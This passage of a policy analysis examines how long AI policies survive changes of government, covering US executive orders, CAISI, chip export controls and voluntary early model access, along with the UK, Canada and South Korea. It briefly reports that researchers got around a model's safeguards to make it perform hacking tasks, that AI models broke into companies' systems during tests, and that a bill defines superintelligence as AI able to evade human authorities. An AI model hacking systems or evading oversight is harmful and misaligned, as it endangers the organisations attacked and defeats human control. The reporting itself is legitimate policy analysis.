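Together, these estimates imply that a statutory agency under an unfriendly president is slightly safer than an agency created by executive action under a friendly one. If so, putting an office that tests AI models in a statute would protect it at least as much as a friendly candidate winning the next presidential election. The estimates are rough because the model assumes that every agency will end eventually, and Lewis acknowledges that the effects could be larger or smaller if some never do.

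A terminated agency's work can also continue elsewhere. In 1995 Congress abolished the Bureau of Mines along with most of its work. It also ended the National Biological Service as an independent agency that year, but most of the staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. Both count as terminations. An agency that only changes its name or moves whole into a larger agency does not count. By this standard, renaming the AI Safety Institute CAISI in 2025 was not a termination, whether or not the office's work changed. The agency figures therefore overstate how often government work stops, and they also miss cases where an office survives but its purpose changes.

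Programs and laws seem to depend on politics in a similar way. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) linked the survival of federal programs from 1971 to 2003 to the party makeup of later Congresses. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan (2008) argue that legislators are more likely to change a complex law, because its effects were uncertain when it passed. They also argue that later majorities are more likely to change a law that divided the legislature. An AI law passed with bipartisan support could avoid that division, but it would probably still be complex and therefore more likely to be changed.

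### Policies that barely passed and barely failed

Counting repeals shows how long policies last, but not how much difference passing them made. A popular policy that loses a vote may pass a few years later anyway, in which case winning the first vote would only have put it in place sooner. Simply comparing policies that passed with policies that failed doesn't show the effect of passing them either, because the ones that passed were usually already more popular.

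The economist Zach Freitas-Groff avoided this problem with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. A policy that wins 50.5% of the vote in a referendum has almost the same support as one that wins 49.5%, and bad weather on election day could have reversed their results. If the winners are in force much more often than the losers decades later, the likely reason is that they passed.

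Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reproduces the abstract of a study of more than 800 state policies that Americans voted on in close referendums since 1900, with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Passing raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers. Many of the losers passed within the first few years or decades after the vote, and the gap hardly closed after that.

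A gap of 40 points that lasts for a century adds up to about 40 extra years in force. Freitas-Groff expects the gap to last well beyond a century and thinks the true average is probably at least 100 years. Charities that fund policy campaigns had typically assumed about five years.

The 40-point gap understates what a campaign can achieve, because supporters who lose can try again. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) used the same method on local votes to preserve land and found that places where a measure narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more such referendums than places where one narrowly passed. Freitas-Groff estimates that if nobody tried again after a loss, winning would raise the chance of having the policy later by around 60 points. This estimate requires the stronger assumption that a win has the same effect on the first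 attempt as on any later one.

Freitas-Groff argues that the outcomes persist because people stop paying attention. A policy usually gets onto the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then falls back to normal, so few people care enough to repeal a policy that passed or revive one that failed. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters change their minds once a policy is in place, or that policies build their own support over time. This counts against policy feedback as a general explanation of why policies last, though it may still explain some cases, such as Medicare.

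The results were similar across policy topics and political leanings, and policies with large effects on state budgets lasted as well as others. So the persistence doesn't come only from trivial policies that nobody would bother to repeal. But there were exceptions:

- Passing made less lasting difference for policies that had a lot of news coverage before the election cycle or directly affected many people.
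- It also made less difference for policies that are easy to adjust, such as taxes. Failed bills in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, so the effect of passing on whether some version eventually became law may disappear.
- In a simulation, the effect after 100 years was about 25% smaller for proposals with more than 55% support, because popular proposals are more likely to pass eventually.

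The samples from Congress and from other countries' referendums are also much smaller and end earlier, although the pattern looks similar.

### Applying these rates to AI policy

AI safety laws resemble the exceptions in Freitas-Groff's data. They get heavy news coverage, and legislators can easily weaken them by raising a threshold, cutting a fine or delaying a start date. If a strict AI bill fails, the realistic alternative is often a milder one a few years later. The benefit of passing the strict bill is then a few extra years with a law and stricter rules after that, rather than a century of having a policy instead of none.

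Attention to AI may not fade in the usual way either. After a state votes on a land purchase, people can forget about it, but new models and accidents will keep bringing AI back into the news. Each time, opponents get another chance to repeal a rule and supporters to strengthen it. If Freitas-Groff's explanation is right, an obscure reporting duty should last longer than a famous law because fewer people will remember to fight over it.

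Technological change could limit a policy's effect more than politics does. Freitas-Groff suggests that policies persist for so long that many will become irrelevant before anyone repeals them, and mentions AI that transforms society as one reason to assume a shorter period of impact. The orders that Reagan revoked in 1986 had remained legally in force long after they stopped having any effect. These studies would also count an AI law as surviving if it applied only to models trained in a way that nobody uses anymore. Whether a policy would still be in force in 2126 hardly matters if it is meant to reduce risks over the next decade.

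AI laws have too short a record to replace these comparisons. Suppose five AI laws each go a year without repeal. If each law's true annual risk of repeal were 10%, all five would survive the year 59% of the time, and even at 20% they would do so about a third of the time. Several more years must pass before the survival of a handful of state laws is much evidence of their durability.

Until then, the choice of comparison matters most for executive orders. For an AI safety order that one party signs and the other inherits, the 11% average is too low because it includes routine orders and terms in which the same president stayed in office. The recent figures of 33% and 64% are a better starting point, and the estimate should be higher than both for an order that the new president campaigned against.

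These rates can replace the invented 50% chance of revocation in the earlier comparison between an order and a statute. If the order still has an 80% chance of being signed and a new president takes office after two of the ten years, it can be expected to be in force for 5.9 years with a 33% chance of revocation, or 3.9 years with a 64% chance. A statute with a 20% chance of passing and an annual hazard rate of 4%, the average for Lewis's agencies, can be expected to be in force for 1.7 years. The statute would have to do about 2 to 3.5 times as much good per year to match the order.

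## US federal AI policy through changes of president

The White House and federal agencies have made most US AI policy, which has now been through two changes of president, from Donald Trump to Joe Biden in 2021 and back to Trump in 2025. Biden kept the AI orders he inherited from Trump. When Trump returned to office, he revoked Biden's orders, but his officials continued some of the same work under new names. The table lists the main policies that one president left to the other.

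| Policy | Instrument | Author | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Initiative (2019) | Executive order 13859 | Trump | Biden kept it |
| Principles and public lists for agencies' own AI use (2020) | Executive order 13960 | Trump | Biden kept it |
| Chip export controls on China (2022) | Agency rules | Biden | Trump kept them, loosened them in January 2026 and extended them that November |
| NIST's AI risk framework (2023) | Voluntary guidance that a statute requires | Biden | Trump kept it but called for a partial rewrite |
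| General AI order, with a reporting duty for large training runs (2023) | Executive order 14110 | Biden | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute (2023) | Office within the Commerce Department | Biden | Trump's officials renamed it CAISI and narrowed its mission |
| Rules for agencies' AI use (2024) | Budget-office memorandum M-24-10 | Biden | Trump's budget office rewrote it as M-25-21 |
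| Screening of synthetic DNA orders (2024) | Condition on federal research money | Biden | Trump ordered a rewrite, and his officials missed the deadline |
| AI data centers on federal land (January 2025) | Executive order 14141 | Biden | Trump revoked it in July 2025 and signed a similar one |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Agency rule | Biden | Trump's officials stopped enforcing it in May 2025 and revoked most of it in November 2026 |

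Trump's newer executive orders on AI have not yet been through a change of president. They include Order 14179, which set out his second-term AI policy, 14365, which targets state AI laws, and 14409, which gives officials a way to see the most capable models early.

### What Biden kept in 2021

In February 2019 Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which created the American AI Initiative and told agencies to favor AI in their research budgets, share government data and train workers. Biden left the order in place. Congress had just written the program into law, in a defense bill that passed over Trump's veto on January 1, 2021, and neither party was campaigning against AI research.

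Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in December 2020, after losing the election. It set principles for federal agencies' own use of AI and required them to publish a list of those uses every year. Biden kept this order as well, and in 2022 Congress required the lists by law. Trump's budget office still required them in 2025, so this small transparency rule has lasted through two changes of president.

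Neither order required anything of companies, so their survival is weak evidence of how a new president would treat a rule that does. Agencies also didn't always comply. Stanford researchers found in late 2022 that roughly half of the agencies they checked had not published a list, and that most had not produced the plans for regulating AI required under the 2019 order. Biden's officials left the requirements in place but did little to enforce them.

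### What Trump changed in 2025

Biden's order 14110, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office by signing order 14148, was much broader. But it contained only two main kinds of rule for companies, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress. One applied to cloud providers. The other required AI developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the Commerce Department they had done so, how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. Probably no model had used that much computing power when Biden signed the order.

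The reporting duty was easy to cancel because it depended on the order alone. Biden had based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry but doesn't require them to. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it hadn't finalized the regulation when Biden left office. Even a final regulation probably wouldn't have lasted long under Trump's appointees.

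Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. He told his advisers to find and undo any agency actions under Biden's order that hindered American dominance in AI, and he gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its rules for agencies' own use of AI.

The rules on how federal agencies use AI survived much better than the Biden executive order behind them. Under both Biden's memorandum of March 2024 and Trump's of April 2025, each agency must have a chief AI officer, publish a list of its AI uses, test and monitor the riskiest ones, and let people appeal to a human. Biden's version had separate categories for uses that affect people's rights and uses that affect their safety, while Trump's has a single "high-impact" category. Trump's memorandum dropped a separate duty to look for and reduce discrimination, and a right in some cases to opt out and deal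 with a human instead. It also moved the deadline for the main safeguards from December 2024 to April 2026. The rules may have survived largely intact because they bind the government, so no industry was lobbying against them.

The AI Safety Institute was closely linked to Biden. His vice president, Kamala Harris, announced it two days after he signed his AI order, and it was housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In August 2024 it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. No statute created the institute, so Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could have closed it. Instead, he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, evaluate foreign models, and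 resist foreign regulation of American companies.

In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, to evaluate their models before release, according to the blog post *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026). It also measures how far Chinese models are behind. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models that May. In July it judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American one released about six months earlier. Such evaluations give an administration that worries about China a reason to keep funding the office. But the agreements are voluntary, and a single cabinet secretary could still end all of this work.

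In January 2023, NIST had also published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Although the framework came out under Biden, it was required by the law that Congress passed over Trump's veto in 2021. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, but otherwise left it in place.

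Screening of synthetic DNA fared worse, even though both presidents wanted it. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. Under Biden's AI order, the White House science office wrote a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen orders this way. In May 2025 Trump gave the office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and asked for screening that the government could verify. He backed mandatory screening again in his July action plan. The deadline passed in August without a new framework.

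Biden's order on data centers offered federal land to companies that would build AI data centers and supply them with clean power. Trump left the order in place on his first day in office but revoked it in July 2025. His new order kept the offer of federal land and dropped the clean-power condition. Counting revoked orders would therefore overstate how much the policy changed for companies looking for land.

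### Chip export controls

Controls on chip exports have lasted longer than any other federal policy that restricts the leading AI companies or their suppliers. Their legal basis, the Export Control Reform Act, passed in 2018, during Trump's first term. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* traces the effort to keep advanced chips from China back to the same year. In October 2022 Biden's Commerce Department began to require a license for selling the most advanced AI chips to China, and to refuse applications by default. The department tightened the limits a year later, after Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed versions that fell just below them.

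The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued a week before Biden left office, went much further. It would have set up a licensing system for nearly the whole world and covered the weights of some AI models. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the rule and promised a replacement.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took eighteen months to replace the policy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes the bureau as having discarded the old policy before it had a new one. In the meantime, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they appeared to be free to rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. Data centers in Southeast Asia grew quickly to serve these companies.

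Trump also changed his mind about direct chip sales to China. In April 2025 his administration blocked Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed to comply with Biden's limits, but it reversed that decision in July. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25% payment to the US government.

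The payment was legally difficult to collect because the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging fees for export licenses and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the administration instead required the chips, which are made in Taiwan, to pass through the United States for testing, and charged a 25% import tariff when they arrived. The research service considers the legality of this debatable. But it is unclear who could sue, and chipmakers might not want to, because the government could respond to a defeat by refusing their licenses.

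The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the licensing policy on January 15, 2026. Officials now review applications to sell the H200 and similar or weaker chips to China case by case instead of presuming denial. Sales of a chip to China can be at most half of its sales in the United States. The exporter must also certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips.

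The rule took effect the day the bureau published it, because the 2018 act exempts export rules from the usual public comment and delay. A later president could therefore restore the old policy just as quickly. In practice, export rules are closer to executive orders than to ordinary regulations in how easily they can be reversed, so it is more impressive that the 2022 controls have lasted so long.

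Despite having permission to sell H200 chips to China, Nvidia had sold none by February 24, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). On November 19, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 act to publish licensing records for Nvidia and its rival AMD. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reported that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to The Standard's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. All three are on the Pentagon's list of firms that it links to China's military.

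According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), none of the approved chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Because the two companies had not delivered the chips, the decision was still mostly reversible in May.

By then the administration had tightened the controls again. On November 16 it released an interim rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. A seller now needs a license to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to roughly 760 H200 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, lists two other large changes.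 The rule formally revokes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, and it requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. The Trump administration thus revoked most of Biden's rule while adopting a small version of its central idea.

The timing suggests political pressure. Lau and colleagues describe a scandal that autumn over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore accused of helping to get restricted chips to China. In their account, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job over it. But the rule is 132 pages long, so officials had probably been working on it for some time.

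Federal agencies seem to have disagreed about the rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the bureau's rule. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, takes this as a sign of a split between agencies. It adds that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A company that challenges the rule in court could use both facts against the government.

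Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend toward tighter controls since 2022, although "in fits and starts." That fairly describes the whole period, but a particular restriction may not last. For example, the presumption against selling China chips of the H200's class lasted a little over three years.

### Early access to new models

Trump's policy toward AI developers changed even faster. He had revoked Biden's reporting requirement as a burden on innovation. But after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026, officials began to argue about whether the government should see such models before their public release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, floated approving models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think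 tank CSIS. The tech industry and other parts of the White House objected.

The order that Trump signed on June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was much milder. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners," whom they choose with officials. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

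Trump kept Biden's testing office, CAISI, but then gave the lead on the most sensitive testing to agencies concerned with finance, defense and homeland security. They only have to consult NIST, CAISI's parent.

Some observers thought the order mattered more than its voluntary language suggested. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued that a mandatory system would need this kind of government benchmark, and that the benchmark was a firmer basis for oversight than the computing-power threshold in Biden's order.

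Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department imposed a mandatory control. It sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring an export license before any foreign national could use two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards and gotten it to perform hacking tasks. By some reports, Anthropic had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company argued that other public models could already do what the researchers had shown. A White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

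The government restored access for some trusted partners on June 26, and Fable returned for everyone on July 1. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved American organizations. In exchange for the restored access, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. These promises resemble the duties in Biden's revoked order, but they bind only one company, through a private deal. The National Law Review notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

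On the day the first partners regained access, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that the administration approved a broad launch on July 8. Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and refused to publish it.

Several writers describe the result as licensing in all but name. The first was probably a contributor to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), who predicted this when Trump signed the order and by June 26 considered the prediction proven. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, used the phrase "de facto AI model licensing system" in its title. The article pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it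 stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The main argument, which Conner had made in the August article for the Center for American Progress, was that no single step amounted to licensing, but a request to delay a launch carried an implicit threat because OpenAI had just watched the government switch off a competitor's best models. This is a persuasive account of OpenAI's motives, but events involving two companies in one summer are thin evidence of a licensing system. The government has shown that it can demand a license for a particular model whenever it chooses, which gives developers less certainty than a formal system would.

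Officials may have kept the arrangement informal because they lacked the legal authority to make it mandatory. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, a mandatory permit system would need statutory authority, and the order invokes none, so courts would quickly have blocked such a system. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, finds no legal basis for the process, only government pressure and the labs' likely calculation that resisting would be worse for them than cooperating.

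It is hard to say how long such an arrangement will last. The next president could drop it without signing anything, but might want to keep the power. There is also no published rule for courts to strike down or Congress to repeal, and De Mooy worries that the process could become permanent without any public debate. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, at first perhaps on security and eventually on what a model is allowed to output. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, in the newsletter Transformer, suggests that the shutdown might have had less to do with AI policy than with the administration's long feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models. If so, the shutdown is weak evidence of what another president would do.

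In practice, this went well beyond the reporting requirement in Biden's order, which Trump had revoked less than seventeen months earlier. That order made developers report their test results but gave officials no power to delay a launch. Anyone who forecast in early 2025 that Trump's presidency would keep the government away from frontier models until at least 2029 would have been wrong within a year and a half.

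### Why some policies survived

A policy's legal form partly explains whether it survived. Trump revoked both of the Biden executive orders in the table and kept the NIST framework, which a statute requires. But Biden kept both of Trump's orders, so executive orders can outlast the president who signed them. The 2022 chip controls and the AI Diffusion Rule were both agency rules under the same statute, and only the chip controls survived.

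Whether a statute requires a policy or only permits it seems to matter more. Congress required the AI research program, the lists of agencies' AI uses and the NIST framework, and all three outlasted a change of party. The Defense Production Act only permitted the reporting duty. However, Congress tends to require things that both parties already accept, so those three policies might have lasted without a statute, and a statute might not protect a policy that one party strongly opposes.

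Another explanation, that national security policies survive and civil rights policies do not, fits the changes within policies better than the fate of whole policies. Trump's officials cut discrimination checks from the budget-office rules, called for NIST to drop references to diversity, and pointed CAISI toward cyberattacks and weapons. But Trump also ended Biden's reporting duty, which used a defense law, and the AI Diffusion Rule, which was meant to keep chips away from rivals. DNA screening, which is clearly a security measure, fell into a gap that nobody seems to have intended. A policy's subject may instead affect whether it comes back. After Mythos, Trump's officials wanted early information about dangerous models, much as Biden's had.

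Trump often replaced Biden's AI policies with similar ones, partly because the originals were associated with Biden. He had campaigned against Biden's AI order by name, so keeping it would have embarrassed him even if he had come to like parts of it. The data center order, the safety institute and the budget-office memorandum all lost their Biden-era names but kept much of their content. The main exception is the 2022 chip controls, which Trump kept even though Biden had announced them prominently. They continued something Trump had begun, however, and he could present them as his own.

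This suggests that people trying to protect an AI policy should consider its name and who gets credit for it. An office with a dull technical name is easier for the other party to keep. But a new name can hide a large change in what an office does, as with CAISI, so an office that survives under a new name may preserve less of the original policy than it appears to.

Two changes of president can't settle which explanation is right. Several of the ten policy outcomes in the table followed from the same decision to revoke Biden's AI order, so the ten aren't independent tests. It is more accurate to count two observations: one president kept his rival's AI orders and the other revoked them. If every new president decided by flipping a coin, there would be a 50% chance of that split. Trump was also involved in both handovers, and AI became far more important and controversial between them, so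 almost any difference between 2021 and 2025 could be the cause.

Cost to companies is another explanation, and it overlaps with those based on law and party. The reporting duty and the AI Diffusion Rule were among the few policies here that demanded much of companies, and both are gone. The 2022 chip controls cost Nvidia a great deal and survived only until months of lobbying by Huang won permission to export the H200.

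A Democratic president in January 2029 would provide a better test of whether a policy's subject matters more to its survival than its legal form or author. CAISI and the early-access framework both deal with national security, both are Trump's in their present form, and no statute will require either unless Congress acts first. Keeping them unchanged would suggest that the subject matters more, while ending them for good would suggest that it matters less. Renaming them but continuing much of the same work would be consistent with what happened in 2025.

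## AI policy through changes of government in other countries

Both changes of president in the American record involve Donald Trump, so other countries help to show whether the American patterns are specific to him. In the United Kingdom and Canada, the governing party usually controls the elected chamber, which can pass or repeal a law by simple majority, and neither country has anything like the US Senate's 60-vote rule. A British prime minister can therefore write an AI policy into law more easily than a US president can, but a successor can also repeal it more easily.

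The table shows where six policies stood in early December 2026.

| Place | Policy | Change of power | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute (2023) | Conservatives to Labour, 2024 | Kept under a new name, with no statute behind it |
| United Kingdom | Law on the most powerful models (promised in 2024) | Starmer to Burnham, both Labour, 2026 | No government bill |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (introduced in 2022) | Trudeau to Carney, both Liberal, 2025 | Lapsed in January 2025 and not revived |
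| Canada | AI Safety Institute (2024) | Trudeau to Carney | Kept, with more money |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act (2024) | Yoon, a conservative, to Lee, a liberal, 2025 | In force since January 2026, with penalties suspended |
| European Union | High-risk duties in the AI Act (2024) | Same Commission president | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

### The United Kingdom

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute after hosting an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The institute was the first government-backed body of its kind, according to the OECD, and the template for others, including the American office now called CAISI. It tests advanced models before and after release, with the developers' agreement.

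Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute. In 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute and widened its remit to include AI-enabled cyberattacks. Labour also promised more than Sunak had. Its first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative plans, proposed requirements for developers of the most powerful models, although Coulter reported for Reuters that it named no specific law. Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) records firmer promises from January 2025, when the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation, said it would shortly consult on binding rules, and committed to giving the institute a statutory basis.

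The UK government has not introduced that legislation. The King's Speech of May 2026 announced 37 bills, none of them an AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the speech did include a bill that would temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses could test AI products. Andy Burnham has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports no progress under him either.

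Labour wants to attract AI companies, and the voluntary system already gives ministers much of what they would want from a law. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. He would consider regulation if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The institute's success may have made a law seem less urgent. Ministers may also have wanted to avoid another fight over AI and copyright, which had dominated the last stage of a separate data bill.

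Voluntary access also depends on a foreign government. The Trump administration blocked non-US testing bodies from accessing frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Narayan announced on October 12 that the institute had resumed testing. A British statute might not have helped much, because the developers are American.

Pressure for a law grew in the second half of 2026, after AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests. Narayan, the UK's AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary." In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory powers, timetable or obligations on developers. The most modest measure under consideration was to require incident reporting through a cybersecurity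 bill already in the House of Lords. Polo pointed out that even this might apply only to operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident, and not to AI companies.

Some members of Parliament want far more. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes a proposal for a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause risky training and suspend services. Alex Sobel, a Labour member, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralize or evade the responsible human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). But individual members' bills rarely become law without government support, and the government had recently rejected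 even an emergency "kill switch."

### Canada

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, in the same bill as two privacy acts. AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, keep records, and disclose key information. It would also have established fines and criminal offenses for violations.

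The bill had little support, even among people who wanted regulation. *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025) reports that officials developed it mostly behind closed doors with selected industry representatives. A parliamentary committee called 137 witnesses. Critics included unions, artists' groups, Amnesty International and the Assembly of First Nations, and many of them found the bill too vague or too weak. The government offered amendments in November 2023, but the committee was still reviewing the bill clause by clause when Trudeau prorogued Parliament on January 6, 2025, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Prorogation ends the parliamentary session and kills every pending bill (Blakes, 2025).

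Attard-Frost expected the Conservatives to win the next election and regulate AI more lightly. The Liberals won under Mark Carney, but they also chose lighter regulation. In June 2025, Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation," according to meadowlakeNOW's *New AI minister says Canada won't 'over-index' on AI regulation* (2025). Solomon told The Logic (2025) that the government would not bring back AIDA in full but might revive parts of it, and that Canada could not regulate alone. A year later, the government published a national AI strategy without an AI statute, which Mondaq's *Canada's National AI Strategy* summarized as "No near-term return to AIDA."

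Carney's government did revive the privacy half of the old package, introducing Bill C-36 on June 15, 2026 (Mondaq, *A Framework Without A Rulebook*). Another bill, C-34, would put duties on online platforms and create a digital safety regulator, with a maximum penalty of $10 million or 3% of global revenue (BetaKit, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*). In late November C-34 was still in committee, where Conservatives were objecting on free-speech grounds (CityNews, *Civil liberties group says digital safety bill risks censorship, 'shadow banning'*, 2026). When reporters asked whether Canada was leading on AI safety, Solomon pointed to proposed rules for chatbots (Global News, *Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety, minister says*). These measures deal with privacy, children and harmful content, and would do little about a frontier model that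 can hack a power company.

Canada's AI Safety Institute outlasted both AIDA and the Trudeau government. Trudeau's government launched it on November 12, 2024, eight weeks before the bill died, with C$50 million over five years. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) presents the institute and the bill as parts of one strategy. Carney's government kept the institute and, in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, promised a C$50 million expansion. On December 3, 2026, Solomon announced another C$2 million for the institute's cybersecurity work, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Carney has proposed such a board, modeled on the international body that monitors the financial system, but Solomon would not confirm that it will exist.

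Geist (2026), a law professor, observed that spending money is the easy part and that the strategy defers many of the hard choices. Canada's institute started with a budget of about C$10 million a year and imposes no obligations on companies. Reviving AIDA would have meant reopening a bill that had satisfied neither industry nor its critics. Because the bill had never taken effect, policy feedback had not given anyone a stake in defending it.

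### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act is the only binding AI law among these cases that carried over from one party's presidency to another's. The National Assembly approved it in December 2024, the same month President Yoon Suk Yeol briefly imposed martial law. Yoon left office after an impeachment, and Lee Jae Myung of the liberal Democratic Party became president (Kim, 2026, *South Korean law targeting 'fake news' takes effect*). Lee's government brought the act into force on January 22, 2026.

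This was an easy test because Lee's Democratic Party already held a majority in the Assembly when the act passed, and could have blocked it by voting together. Lee therefore inherited a law that his own party had accepted.

In practice, the act also required little of companies at first beyond labeling AI-generated content. It covers "high-impact" uses of AI and sets safety duties for the most powerful models. But in January 2026 the government believed that no domestic service counted as high-impact and that no existing model anywhere was powerful enough to fall under the safety duties, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

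The penalties are also small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and applies only to a company that ignores an order to correct a violation. For comparison, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) reports that a foreign AI company must appoint a local representative if its global revenue reaches 1 trillion won. The maximum fine is 0.003% of that amount. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year without fines or investigations, and said it might extend the period.

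Some companies still objected. The News International's *South Korea passes world's first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation* quotes Lim Jung-wook of the Startup Alliance, an industry group, asking why Korean firms had to go first. But complete repeal would also take benefits away from the industry, because the act provides a legal basis for research funding, help for startups and new data centers, according to Cho's *Could you be fined for AI content?* (2026). Legislators have since added to these benefits with an amendment, effective July 21, that requires public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). The same article reports that companies were still complaining about how the government decides what is high-impact.

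### The European Union

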